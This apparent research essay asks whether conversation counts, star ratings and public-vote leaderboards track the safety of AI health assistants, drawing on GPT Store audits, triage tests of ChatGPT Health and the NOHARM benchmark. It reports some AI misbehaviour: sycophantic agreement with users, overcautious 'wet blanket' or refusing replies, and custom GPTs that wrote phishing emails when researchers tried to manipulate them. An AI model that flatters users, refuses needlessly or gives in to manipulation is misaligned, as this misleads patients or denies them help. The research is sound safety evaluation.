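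Heavy use can be a warning sign. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This may be because lonely or unhappy people use it more, but ranking assistants by number of conversations would still count that heavy use in the assistant's favour.

Commercial pressure continued after the April mistake. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users and pointed them to a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by year's end. OpenAI has since let users choose a friendlier personality, and says feedback from GPT-4o's fans shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

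### Sycophancy in newer models

Measurements from 2026 suggest that sycophancy is still common but not steadily getting worse. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear upward trend in sycophancy. Their more sycophantic chatbot went well beyond any on the market, so companies could make their assistants much more flattering than they do.

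Naveed and Fain found that GPT-5.4-mini, without special instructions, agreed with the user's stated opinion in 72% to 80% of cases, depending on the topic. Each question had two possible answers, so a model that ignored the user's opinion would agree about half the time. OpenAI's larger flagship model may do better. Instructing GPT-5.4-mini to put accuracy first cut agreement to 55% on one of the three sets of questions, so a developer can reduce sycophancy substantially with a few sentences. The instruction also led to lower ratings for trust and satisfaction.

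Anthropic reported in June 2026 that sycophancy had "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6, but that "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising, had become slightly more common. An assistant that discourages people for no good reason deserves a lower rating. But users may give the same low rating to an assistant that correctly tells them to stop fasting or see a doctor tonight, so star ratings don't distinguish between the two.

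## Audits of medical assistants in the GPT Store

Experiments in which people rate single answers don't show whether the assistants they choose are safe. The GPT Store allowed a more direct test because it displayed conversation counts and star ratings for custom GPTs, and outsiders could question the same GPTs and score their answers. In the largest audit of medical GPTs, conversation counts had almost no relationship with accuracy. The most popular GPTs were also more likely than obscure ones to advertise services that OpenAI's rules forbid.

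### What users of the store saw

The store had no complete list of GPTs. Its front page showed about a dozen leading GPTs in each category, and a keyword search returned about ten at a time. The categories included Education and Lifestyle but not health, so people looking for medical help had to search. The store rounded conversation counts above 100 (to "2K+", for example), and each GPT's page showed its average rating and the number of users who had given each star rating.

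Conversations were concentrated in a small number of GPTs, and most GPTs had no ratings. Zhao, Ikram and Kaafar (2024), in *GPTs Window Shopping*, analysed 334,000 GPTs and found that the top 12 in each category accounted for about a third of all conversations. They also found that 91% of the GPTs they analysed had no ratings. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A First Look at GPT Apps*, followed two independent directories of GPTs for ten months and found that over 80% of the GPTs in both had fewer than 100 conversations. Su, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *GPT Store Mining and Analysis*, collected data on 722,349 GPTs in January 2025 and found that about 90% had fewer than 100 conversations and fewer than 0.1% had more than 100,000.

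Users still relied on conversation counts and ratings where they existed. In a survey by Su and colleagues, 35 of 41 users of the store agreed that conversation volume influenced which GPT they chose, and 31 said the same of ratings. The sample was small, and nearly half of the respondents were students.

Popularity and user ratings were hardly correlated in the GPT Store. In *GPT Store Mining and Analysis*, Su, Zhao and colleagues (2024) took the 1,000 most used GPTs in each of eight categories and focused on those with more than ten ratings. The correlation between number of conversations and average rating ranged from −0.15 to 0.07 across the categories.

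Zhang and colleagues found a much higher correlation of 0.56. They also found a correlation of 0.96 between a GPT's average rating and its number of ratings, which is implausibly high unless they counted unrated GPTs, over 80% of the total, as having zero stars. If so, the 0.56 mostly shows that heavily used GPTs were more likely to have a rating at all.

The most recent audit used data from January 2026. OpenAI is now retiring custom GPTs, so the audit describes the store near its end.

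### Counts that may be inflated

Zhao and colleagues describe the conversation count as the number of separate conversations, while Su and colleagues write that every query added to it. If every query counted, a companion or therapy GPT that people talk to for an hour would look far more popular than one that answers a question in a single reply, even with the same number of users.

Three of the seven users whom Su and colleagues interviewed for the 2025 paper also raised security problems such as manipulated rankings and fake accounts. One who had found GPTs boosted this way said it was then impossible to tell which were really good.

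Mismatches between conversation counts and ratings add to the suspicion. In most categories, average ratings fell among the GPTs with the most conversations. One developer, gptonline.ai, had 48 million conversations across 26 GPTs, while another had about 42,000 across 9,401. Su and colleagues took this contrast as a sign that users reward quality, but a busy website that sends its visitors to a GPT or a program that opens conversations automatically could produce the same numbers.

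A popular GPT can also have poor ratings for innocent reasons. Image generators had the most conversations per GPT and the lowest average rating (3.5), probably because many people tried them and expected better pictures. A high conversation count with a low rating is therefore a reason to look more closely at a GPT, but not proof that anyone cheated.

Zhang and colleagues found that over 700 of the 10,000 most used GPTs shared a name and a nearly identical description with at least one other GPT. In one week in March 2024, the GPTs ranked third and eighth in the same category had identical instructions, so a user who chose the third because of its rank would have got essentially the same product as the eighth.

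Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues (2025) worried that developers could inflate their counts with automation software, so they built a popularity score that also used the average rating and the number of reviews. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem*, they tested 14,904 GPTs with prompts designed to make them break their rules, for example by writing a phishing email. Less popular GPTs were generally somewhat easier to manipulate, though those in the middle were often easier to manipulate than those at the bottom. Over 90% wrote the phishing email at every level of popularity.

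The researchers compared groups and did not calculate a correlation, so their results allow only a rough inference that popular GPTs were slightly more resistant. They also tested how GPTs respond to users who want to misuse them, and a GPT that is easy to trick might still give good advice to a woman who asks in good faith about her swollen calf.

### Testing 1,500 medical GPTs

Two of the same researchers tested medical advice directly. In *Do No Harm?*, Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood (2026) searched the store for 171 medical keywords in January 2026 and found 9,245 GPTs. They read the names and descriptions and removed the GPTs that weren't medical, which left 6,233. Of these, 86% had about 100 conversations or fewer, and 91% had no ratings. One author had published 690 of them, and the store gave no information about that author's expertise.

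Ratings could not have distinguished much between the medical GPTs, because 536 of the 573 with ratings averaged at least four stars and only two averaged less than three.

OpenAI's limits on messages would have made it take over a year to test all 6,233, so Ogundoyin and colleagues tested 1,500. They chose the 1,000 with the most conversations, 250 at random from the middle and 250 from the bottom. They gave each GPT a clinical scenario from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, and asked the same question five times. They then scored the answers in four ways:

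- Accuracy: Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored each answer from 0 to 1 for factual accuracy, completeness, consistency with the question, reliability of citations and soundness of reasoning.
- Two measures of relevance: one language model estimated how likely the answer's wording was given the question, and another measured how similar the two were in meaning.
- Stability: a measure called semantic entropy estimated how uncertain the GPT was about its answer, with lower values meaning more stable output.

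People also checked the answers of 300 GPTs and agreed with the automated scores at least 90% of the time. The table shows the results for accuracy, relevance and stability by popularity, along with a separate check on OpenAI's rules:

| Share of GPTs that | Top 1,000 | Middle 250 | Bottom 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| scored below 0.8 for accuracy | 25% | 22% | 30% |
| gave answers closely related to the question (likelihood measure) | 42% | 30% | 25% |
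| gave answers closely related to the question (similarity measure) | 28% | 10% | 8% |
| gave stable answers | 79% | 33% | 10% |
| appeared to break OpenAI's rules | 54% | 48% | 34% |

Popular GPTs did better on relevance and stability, but these measures are weak evidence of safety. Both relevance measures compare the answer with the question, not with the correct diagnosis, so an answer that repeats the patient's details can score well and still be wrong. A GPT can also be stable because it makes the same mistake every time.

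The stability figures need extra caution because it is unclear what they are based on. The formula uses the probability that the model assigned to each piece of text, but the researchers write that they excluded these probabilities from their access to the GPTs because an ordinary user could not see them.

Accuracy, the most relevant measure, did not improve steadily with popularity. The middle group did best, and the difference between the top and bottom groups (25% versus 30%) could be due to chance.

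### The correlation with use and reviews

Ogundoyin and colleagues also tested the relationship directly among the top 1,000 assistants, the only group with enough reviews. The number of conversations had a correlation of −0.03 with the accuracy score and between −0.03 and 0.01 with the other three measures. Correlations for the numbers of positive and negative reviews were also close to zero, between −0.04 and 0.07.

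In this sample of 1,000, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation between use and accuracy score runs from about −0.10 to 0.03, which rules out even a weak positive relationship within the group.

Range restriction is also less of a problem here than in the surveys of websites. Only 899 of the 6,233 medical GPTs had 200 or more conversations, so the top 1,000 ranged from roughly 100 conversations to as many as several million. Users could see these counts but could infer almost nothing from them about how accurate each GPT was on this test.

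The accuracy score is the weakest part of the test, because one exam question is a noisy measure of how good a GPT is. Random error in the scores shrinks a correlation, but probably not by enough to hide a strong one. If only 10% of the variation in the scores reflected lasting differences between GPTs, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.3 × √0.1 = 0.09, still well above what the researchers found.

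A bigger concern is that exam questions may not measure safety at all. MedQA questions present a patient's relevant details in medical language and ask for an answer. Real users leave details out, and a safe assistant has to ask for them or tell the user to see a doctor. The scoring could also penalize caution. Five GPTs scored zero for accuracy because they refused to give medical advice, and four of them were among the top 1,000. Refusing may have been the safest response, or it may have left users without help they needed, but it isn't the same as giving a wrong diagnosis.

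The researchers overstate two findings. They write that less reliable GPTs often received more positive feedback, but the correlations are too close to zero to support that. They also conclude that ratings don't track safety, but the correlations they report are with the numbers of positive and negative reviews. Those numbers mostly measure popularity, because GPTs with more users get more reviews of both kinds. The paper gives no correlation for the average star rating, so its evidence about stars is indirect. The averages varied so little that they could hardly have helped anyone identify safer GPTs.

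### GPTs that promised too much

To check whether GPTs followed OpenAI's rules, Ogundoyin and colleagues gave Gemini each GPT's name, description and suggested opening questions, but not its answers, and had it score the risk of four kinds of misuse: improper health consultations, scams, privacy violations and illegal activities. They counted a GPT as breaking the rules if it scored above 0.45, a threshold they chose by sorting the scores into two clusters.

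By this measure, 54% of the top 1,000 broke the rules, compared with 34% of the bottom 250. That gap is far too large to be due to chance. The researchers write that the most popular GPTs had slightly lower risk, which seems to conflict with their percentages.

One explanation is that bold promises attract users. Someone with a worrying symptom is more likely to click on a GPT that offers an instant diagnosis than on one that offers general health information. If so, some GPTs get higher counts partly by doing what the rules were meant to prevent. Another explanation is that little-known GPTs often have short descriptions or no suggested questions, which leaves the judge less text in which to find a violation. Most disagreements between human reviewers and Gemini involved sparse or vague descriptions.

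OpenAI's rules are also stricter than a safety test would be, since a GPT can break them by offering a personal consultation and still give sound advice. The 54% figure therefore shows that popularity was a poor guide to which GPTs followed the rules, but it doesn't mean that half of the popular ones were dangerous.

The privacy check covered the 170 medical GPTs that could send data to outside services. Only 73 (43%) linked to a privacy policy that the researchers could open. The others gave a broken link, a disabled page or nothing useful. The team extracted the text of 38 policies, and nearly 70% of them scored below the team's threshold, often because they didn't explain how the developer shared data or what rights users had. GPTs with poor privacy documentation had 984 conversations on average, and some had more than 25,000. The researchers didn't test whether privacy varied with popularity,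 so these figures show only that many people used such GPTs.

### One model behind many assistants

Popularity could hardly track accuracy because the GPTs were so similar. A developer can add instructions, files and connections to a custom GPT, but OpenAI supplies the model that writes the answers. To measure how much difference customising makes, Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Chatbots*, tested 782 GPTs for romance, cybersecurity and academic work. Each GPT got five prompts, such as a request for a tool to monitor someone without consent. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the prompts and judged the answers, and a GPT failed if any one answer broke OpenAI's rules. By that strict standard, 58.7% failed.

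They then sent the same prompts to GPT-4 without customisation, which was possible for 688 of the GPTs. The result was the same 93% of the time. In 34 cases the custom GPT failed and GPT-4 passed, and in 14 cases the reverse happened. So most failures came from the underlying model, and customising slightly raised the failure rate overall.

Ogundoyin and colleagues put ten open-source medical models through the same accuracy test as the store's GPTs. The GPTs averaged 0.92 and the open-source models 0.46. The best of the ten, Galactica, scored 0.65. Results for relevance and stability were mixed, with the open-source models slightly ahead on stability. The accuracy gap is another point in favour of popularity, because someone who picked the famous platform over an obscure specialist model would have chosen a much more accurate model. But the ten models date from 2022 to 2024, and most are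 small, so the gap is weak evidence about the open models available in late 2026.

Popularity may therefore help someone choose between platforms that run different models, but it may hardly help them choose between GPTs that run the same model. PageRank had similar limits in the website surveys.

Rodriguez and colleagues also found that GPTs that followed the rules had slightly more chats than those that didn't, but the relationship was tiny (a rank correlation of 0.07), and two of their four statistical tests didn't detect it. Even this small difference may come from mixing different kinds of GPT. The cybersecurity group included ordinary coding helpers, and only 7.4% of that group failed. If coding helpers have more users than romantic companions, popular GPTs will look more compliant overall even if popularity and compliance are unrelated within each group.

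The researchers did not test whether higher-rated GPTs were more compliant. Most ratings fell between 4.0 and 4.5, although more than half of the GPTs had failed, so users probably got little warning from the star ratings.

### Therapists and companions

In September 2024, the GPT Store had at least 1,055 health GPTs, more than half of them for psychology. Of all the health GPTs, 624 used a professional title such as therapist, doctor or nurse in their name or description. Six of the ten most used had names like these, about the same proportion as in the whole group, so heavy use was no sign that a GPT avoided such titles. None of the 1,055 was an approved medical device in the United States, the European Union or Australia, although a GPT that gives only general information may not need approval.

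One GPT, "Therapist • Psychologist (non-medical therapy)", had more than 200,000 conversations, about 55% of the total for all 1,055 GPTs. When asked who it was for and what evidence showed it was safe, it replied that it couldn't share that information. Its advice may have been good or bad, but a new user comparing conversation counts would have had a strong reason to pick it and no evidence about its safety.

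The best evidence on companions comes from Rodriguez and colleagues' tests of romantic GPTs. In those tests, 98.0% of the GPTs broke OpenAI's rule against GPTs dedicated to romantic companionship. They played a partner or used affectionate language, and some linked to outside services that advertised similar chatbots. Several consistently adopted romantic personas when GPT-4 and GPT-4o didn't, so the developers' instructions did matter here.

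The failure rate was so high that no count or rating could have led a user to a companion that followed the rule. A companion can break the rule without causing harm, and some lonely people may benefit from one. However, the researchers interpreted the rule as also covering GPTs that encourage users to depend on them emotionally. Heavy use can be a sign of that dependence, so the count is a less reliable guide to safety for companions than for GPTs that answer one-off questions.

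The GPTs that Rodriguez and colleagues reported to OpenAI had passed its automated and human checks before publication. When the researchers emailed their evidence, the company replied five days later and asked them to report each GPT separately through a public form, which was impractical for hundreds of GPTs. Two weeks after that reply, seven of the reported GPTs were no longer available, including some that simulated romantic partners or offered sexual guidance to teenagers. The automated evaluation of 782 GPTs cost the researchers $10.06 in AI model fees.

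## Safety tests of the most used assistants and of public-vote rankings

Most custom GPTs gave much the same answers as the model they were built on, so a user's choice of general assistant matters more than their choice of custom GPT. ChatGPT is the obvious assistant to test because it has more than 700 million weekly users, according to Roy Chowdhury and Garimella. Researchers have tested it and its main rivals on invented patients, questions that attract misinformation, and real conversations. Each time they found a worrying share of bad answers, but that share depends heavily on how they asked the questions and scored the answers.

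### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on January 7, 2026. Two days later, researchers at Mount Sinai, a hospital group in New York, began testing its triage, or advice on how urgently someone needs care. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) describes 30 invented patients. Each had two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood results. Three doctors used clinical guidelines to decide how urgently each patient needed care. For half of the patients, they accepted either of two neighbouring levels of urgency.

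The team ran each of the 60 versions under 16 conditions. They varied whether the patient was Black or white, whether the patient was a man or a woman, whether a friend or relative had played down the symptoms, and whether something such as a lack of insurance made care hard to get. That produced 960 answers, all from a version that ran on a GPT-5-mini model. These are the results for the 480 answers with a single right level of urgency, from Ramaswamy and colleagues:

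| What the patient needed | Answers | Right | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care at home | 128 | 35% | – | 65% |
| A doctor within weeks | 128 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| A doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 160 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
| The emergency department now | 64 | 48% | 52% | – |

The 52% in the last row drew most of the attention, but it covers only two illnesses. It represents 33 of 64 answers, which advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours when the patient needed care sooner. Of these, 28 were among the 32 answers about an asthma attack, and 5 were among the 32 about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood of someone who lacks insulin. In the asthma case, ChatGPT Health sometimes identified raised carbon dioxide as an early warning sign, but then treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring.

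One of the journal's reviewers pointed out that changing the patient's race or circumstances hardly affected the answers, so the team hadn't run 960 separate tests. The 64 emergency answers are likewise closer to four tests than to 64. At the reviewers' request, the team added four textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta), and ChatGPT Health got all 128 answers right. Pooling all six illnesses lowers the share of missed emergencies from 52% to 17%. Neither figure is an estimate of how often the tool misses emergencies in real life, because that depends on which emergencies people bring to it.

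One of the 30 patients had a swollen calf after a long journey. The doctors accepted advice to go to the emergency department or to see a doctor within 48 hours. Across the 12 scenarios with those two acceptable answers, ChatGPT Health gave one of them 382 times out of 384, so it gave the calf patient acceptable advice at least 30 times out of 32. The woman in the opening example would probably have got a sensible answer too, although she might not have mentioned her journey, as the prompt did.

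Her family's opinion could also affect the advice. In cases with two acceptable answers, the advice shifted from its usual level of urgency 13% of the time when a friend or relative played down the symptoms, and 3% of the time otherwise. About half of the shifts were towards less urgent care.

Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, about 40 million people a day were using the tool within weeks of its release. That is a lot for such a new product, so the number may well include people who asked ordinary ChatGPT about their health.

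### The suicide banner

ChatGPT Health can show a banner that directs people to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it with seven scenarios about suicidal thoughts, again in two versions and 16 conditions. The banner appeared with 41 of 224 answers. In one scenario, it appeared all 16 times for a patient who had thought of a method of suicide. It never appeared when the researchers added normal laboratory results to the same story.

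The safest reading is that the banner appeared unpredictably, which is a serious fault in a safeguard of this kind. It appeared with 16 of 96 answers (17%) to patients who had thought of a suicide method and 23 of 96 (24%) to patients with active suicidal thoughts but no method. All 16 came from one scenario and all 23 from another, and the researchers found no systematic relationship between the banner and severity. Mount Sinai described the alerts as "inverted relative to clinical risk", which is a stronger claim than the counts support.

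### How much the answer format matters

Ramaswamy and colleagues instructed ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message and to answer with one of four letters, even if it would normally ask a question first. Ordinary users don't write like that. The researchers acknowledged this but argued that their complete, tidy cases were easier than real ones, so error rates in real use were probably no lower.

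Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, put that argument to the test. ChatGPT Health wasn't available where they worked, in Australia, so they gave the 60 cases to six other models, among them GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used the original prompts and also rewrote the cases the way a patient might put them, and they let the models answer either with a letter or in prose:

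| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Acceptable answers, all 60 cases | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 82% | 17% |
| Original | Prose | 81% | 35% |
| Patient's own style | Letter | 84% | 21% |
| Patient's own style | Prose | 79% | 50% |

The last column covers only the four emergency cases behind the 52% figure, without the 16 variations. ChatGPT Health had under-triaged one of those four.

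So the same models look three times as dangerous in one format as in another, and the prose answers behind the 50% weren't reckless. When a case suggested ketoacidosis but gave no blood results, the models typically said that it looked like ketoacidosis and that the patient should test for it now, see someone today, and go to the emergency department if the result was high or they couldn't test. Two AI judges had to convert each answer to a lettered option, and they mostly scored this one as "within 24 to 48 hours". A doctor on the team read two of the answers to these cases without seeing the judges' scores and thought both were safe.

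The answer format can also have the opposite effect. In an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the emergency department in none of 25 attempts when it had to pick a letter, but recommended it in all 25 when it answered in prose.

The doctor also disagreed that the asthma patient in the original test belonged in the emergency department. That matters because asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 misses. The original team is more convincing on the version with test results, where low oxygen and raised carbon dioxide suggest that the patient's breathing may soon fail. On the version with symptoms alone, competent doctors seem to disagree.

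These results undermine the claim that real error rates must be at least as high as the measured rate, but they don't show that ChatGPT Health is safe. The six models also mostly under-triaged the symptoms-only asthma case in every format, and the study did not test the product itself.

A multi-turn conversation would be the most helpful test. 60% of the prose answers made their advice depend on something the patient still had to check or report, and 37% asked a question, which a single-message test can't follow up. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* describes one such test for mental health, in which a language model plays a user with a particular vulnerability and talks to each of nine chatbots for up to ten turns, trying to draw out a concerning reply.

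### Questions that attract misinformation

For an audit in *BMJ Open*, Tiller and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI, DeepSeek and Grok 50 questions each in February 2025, covering cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, they counted an answer as problematic if it could plausibly lead a lay person to ineffective treatment or to harm. Of the 250 answers, 49.6% were problematic, including 19.6% that were highly problematic.

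The researchers wrote the questions to push the chatbots towards bad advice, and acknowledged that this may have exaggerated the problem. Open-ended questions, which mostly asked for lists, produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers. A chatbot asked to list the best supplements, for example, may include some that don't work.

The models were also old. Hedrih (2026), in *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice*, lists them as Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3, Grok 2 and ChatGPT 3.5, which dates from November 2022. If the ChatGPT 3.5 label is right, the audit is weak evidence of what most ChatGPT users were getting, even when it was done.

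The audit gives little evidence for or against a link between popularity and safety. The overall quality of answers didn't differ significantly among the five chatbots, although Gemini did best and Grok gave more highly problematic answers than expected. BMJ Group reports that 29 of Grok's 50 answers were highly problematic, but that figure probably includes the milder grade of problematic answers, since all five chatbots together gave only 49 highly problematic ones.

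### Real health conversations

The donated ChatGPT histories contain questions people really asked, rather than invented ones. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that between 21% and 26% of health conversations were high-risk overall, but the rate varied widely by type of question. Conversations about general health information were high-risk 8% to 12% of the time, depending on the country, compared with 33% to 48% for questions about symptoms or managing an existing condition. More than half of the people who discussed their health with ChatGPT had at least one high-risk conversation.

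One of the researchers read 128 high-risk conversations. ChatGPT gave incorrect or harmful advice in 61 of them, and in 56 it failed to refer the user to a professional or played down the urgency. It advised one parent against tuberculosis screening for a baby who had been exposed to the disease.

The researchers checked only the conversations that the AI judge had flagged, so they don't know how many dangerous answers it missed. They also didn't compare ChatGPT with other assistants, so the study can't show whether its popularity goes with better or worse advice.

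Another problem with scoring each conversation by its worst answer is that longer conversations have more chances to fail. If each answer independently had a 4% chance of being high-risk, a conversation with five answers would have an 18% chance of being high-risk, and one with ten answers would have a 34% chance. The researchers suggest that newer models may sustain longer conversations. Part of the rise in risk from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 could therefore come from people talking to ChatGPT for longer, rather than from worse answers. Users would still be more likely to get a high-risk answer in a longer conversation.

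### How votes become a score

A public-vote leaderboard ranks models by which of two answers people prefer. On LMArena, the best known, a visitor types a question, reads replies from two unnamed models and votes. Because the models are unnamed, their reputation doesn't influence the votes, as it can with star ratings and conversation counts.

Such leaderboards commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a score R such that:

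P(A beats B) = 1 / [1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)]

The leaderboard's scores are the ones that make the recorded votes most likely. A model with a 100-point lead over another is expected to win about 64% of the time, and one with an equal score 50%. The scores only compare models with each other, so they would not show it if every model gave the same dangerous advice about strokes.

Dangerous advice from a single model would barely show up in its score either. Suppose 8% of votes concern health, roughly the share of health conversations in the donated histories. Suppose also that two models are equally good, except that one gives a dangerous answer to 10% of health questions. Even if voters caught every dangerous answer, the worse model would lose an extra 0.4% of its contests, and its score would fall by about 3 points.

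Voters have one advantage over people who rate a single answer, because they see two replies side by side and may notice that only one mentions a blood clot. They might still prefer the more reassuring reply.

Several things unrelated to safety can move a score by more than 3 points:

- Length and style: If voters favour long, neatly formatted answers, models that produce them will rise. A statistician can add length and formatting to the formula and subtract their effect, but an agreeable tone is much harder to count.
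- Selective testing: Suppose a company privately enters ten equally good versions of a model and publishes only the best result. If chance typically moves each score by 10 points, the published one will be about 15 points too high on average.
- The mix of questions: A model that is excellent at coding and mediocre at medicine can rank first if many voters are programmers.

This suggests that any link between votes and medical safety must come from something broader, such as some models being better at most things.

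### Votes against clinical safety

The best evidence on that link comes from *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025). The researchers took 100 real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford and changed details to protect patients. For each case, they listed actions a doctor might take, 4,249 in all. A panel of 29 doctors rated each action on whether its benefits outweighed its harms, and on how badly the patient could suffer if someone wrongly took or omitted it. The researchers compared each model's recommendations with those ratings and combined the errors into a safety score that gave severe errors more weight.

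Among the 31 models in the first edition, the worst made at least one potentially severe error in 22% of cases and the best in about 9%. Omissions caused 77% of the severe errors. Even the worst model did better than offering only reassurance every time, which would have risked severe harm in about 29% of cases. The safest model scored 9.7 percentage points higher than ten internal medicine doctors, who could search the internet but not use AI.

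Those figures measure the potential harm from relying completely on an answer. The automated grader was strict and often counted an action as missing if the model had only implied it. The questions came from doctors, who describe a case better than most patients would.

The safety score had a correlation of 0.64 with the LMArena score, about as strong as the 0.59 between PageRank and guideline scores in the better of the two depression studies. If both measures follow a bell curve, then in a pair of models, the one with the higher LMArena score is also the safer one about 72% of the time. Because the sample had at most 31 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from below 0.4 to about 0.8.

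This is a better result than any count or star rating has produced for AI assistants, but probably not because voters recognise safe medical advice. Safety had almost the same correlation, 0.61, with scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions that involves no voters. A likelier explanation is that both measures reflect general ability, and more capable models leave out fewer important steps. Safety had no significant relationship with scores on MedQA, the exam questions that Ogundoyin and colleagues used to test the GPT Store, which is another reason not to read that audit as a safety test.

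The models recommended between 5 and 14 actions per case on average, and the number they recommended was not clearly related to how many harmful errors they made (r = −0.17). If voters reward longer answers, they are rewarding something that did not predict safety in this test.

The correlation of 0.64 covers both weak and strong models, but most people choose from a few near the top. If those few have 40% of the full spread in votes, adjusting for range restriction lowers the correlation to about 0.32, and the higher-ranked of two models is then safer only about 60% of the time.

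In a later edition, Wu and colleagues found that several specialist medical tools, which look up guidelines and articles before answering, were safer than the leading general models. Someone choosing by popularity would have been unlikely to find these tools. General models still made serious errors. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), which proposes replacing the doctors' ratings with a panel of AI models, reports a worst rate of potential severe harm of 24.6% in a version of the test that covered 20 language models and four specialist tools.

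In one example, a woman with advanced skin cancer had reacted violently to an infusion of an immune drug and wanted to continue. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and consulting her oncologist and an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the best safety score in the first edition, recommended going ahead with the dose, with extra medication and a slower drip.

### Comparing ranks

Draelos and colleagues put patients' questions to four chatbots. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* reports that in their study, 5% of Claude's answers were unsafe, compared with 13% for both GPT-4o and Llama, with Gemini in between. GPT-4o, which tied for the highest rate, was once ChatGPT's default model. This proves very little about use and safety, because with four chatbots the most popular one would land in the bottom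 half by chance half the time.

There is also a more basic difficulty, which is that the order by safety isn't fixed. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave six models the same patient-style messages and changed only how they had to answer. The ranks are by the share of answers with an acceptable level of urgency, so they count excessive caution as an error too:

| Model | Answering with a letter | Answering in prose |
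|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.5% (1st) | 77.1% (4th) |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 86.7% (2nd) | 74.2% (6th) |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.8% (3rd) | 81.7% (joint 1st) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.0% (4th) | 76.7% (5th) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.7% (5th) | 80.8% (3rd) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% (6th) | 81.7% (joint 1st) |

The correlation between the two sets of ranks is about −0.5, so models that did well in one format tended to do badly in the other. With six models and gaps of a few percentage points, much of this could be chance. But when two rankings have a correlation of −0.5, no leaderboard can have a correlation above about 0.5 with both. Even if LMArena's votes ranked the models perfectly for one format, they could be a poor guide to the other.

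The NOHARM rankings seem more robust. The order of the models barely changed when Wu and colleagues penalised long answers or left out whole categories of action, such as medication or counselling. They also kept 70% of the cases private and built two systems that cheated by learning the public cases. Both systems scored almost perfectly on the public cases and clearly worse on the private ones, a pattern that none of the real models showed.

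## How marketplaces could rank and label AI assistants

NOHARM and similar tests can rank AI models by how much harm their advice could do, but the stores where people look for assistants don't use those rankings. Apple, Google and OpenAI each publish some information about how they decide what users see, and none lists a test of clinical safety.

### What the stores disclose

Apple ranks apps partly by popularity. The ranking factors in Apple's *Learn more about search results and ranking* include the number and quality of ratings and reviews, downloads, the launch date, and how well the app's title, keywords and category match the search. Apple's developer guide *App Store search* confirms that ratings and reviews can affect an app's position. Ratings therefore affect which apps users see, and users then compare those apps by their ratings.

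Google says it prioritises relevance, engagement and quality in Play store searches. Quality means that an app runs reliably, looks good, offers customer support and does what users expect. A health assistant could meet all these criteria and still miss the signs of a blood clot. Google makes an exception for searches about Covid-19, working with governments and non-governmental organisations to vet the apps' content, which shows that a store can set a separate standard for a dangerous subject.

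ChatGPT's directory opened to outside developers in December 2025, according to OpenAI's *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* (2025). It now lists the plugins that are replacing custom GPTs. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* set a minimum standard for staying in the directory, and plugins with "high user satisfaction" may get better placement or have ChatGPT suggest them unprompted. A user who asks about a sore calf might therefore see one suggestion and no alternatives. In the forum thread *When Do Our Apps Surface To Users?*, several developers complain that they have to guess what earns better placement or a suggestion.

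The minimum standard has some useful parts. OpenAI verifies developers' identities, which would have helped users of the GPT Store. It also forbids descriptions that steer the model towards one plugin over another, a kind of manipulation that didn't exist when only people did the choosing. The guidelines require accurate results but don't describe any test of medical answers.

Apple can be strict about medical apps. ConductAtlas' *Apple App Store Review Guidelines* (2026) quotes a rule that Apple will reject an app if Apple can't validate the accuracy or method behind a health measurement. In *App Rejected for Diabetes Risk Assessment*, a developer complains that Apple kept rejecting a diabetes risk quiz and asked for approval from health authorities in every country where it would be offered. This is only the developer's account, but it shows that a store can demand more than good ratings.

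### What the new labels cover

Most of the new labels for health AI assess organisations and their procedures. URAC, which accredited health websites two decades ago, now accredits developers and users of health AI. In September 2026 it announced that eight organisations had earned accreditation in less than a year. According to Fierce Healthcare's *URAC starts AI accreditation for users and developers of health AI*, URAC hopes its "gold star" will promote trust in AI. On its *Health Care AI* page, URAC invites developers to present their product as the "gold standard for safety", but a disclaimer on the same page says the accreditation "does not certify legal/regulatory compliance or AI system safety/effectiveness".

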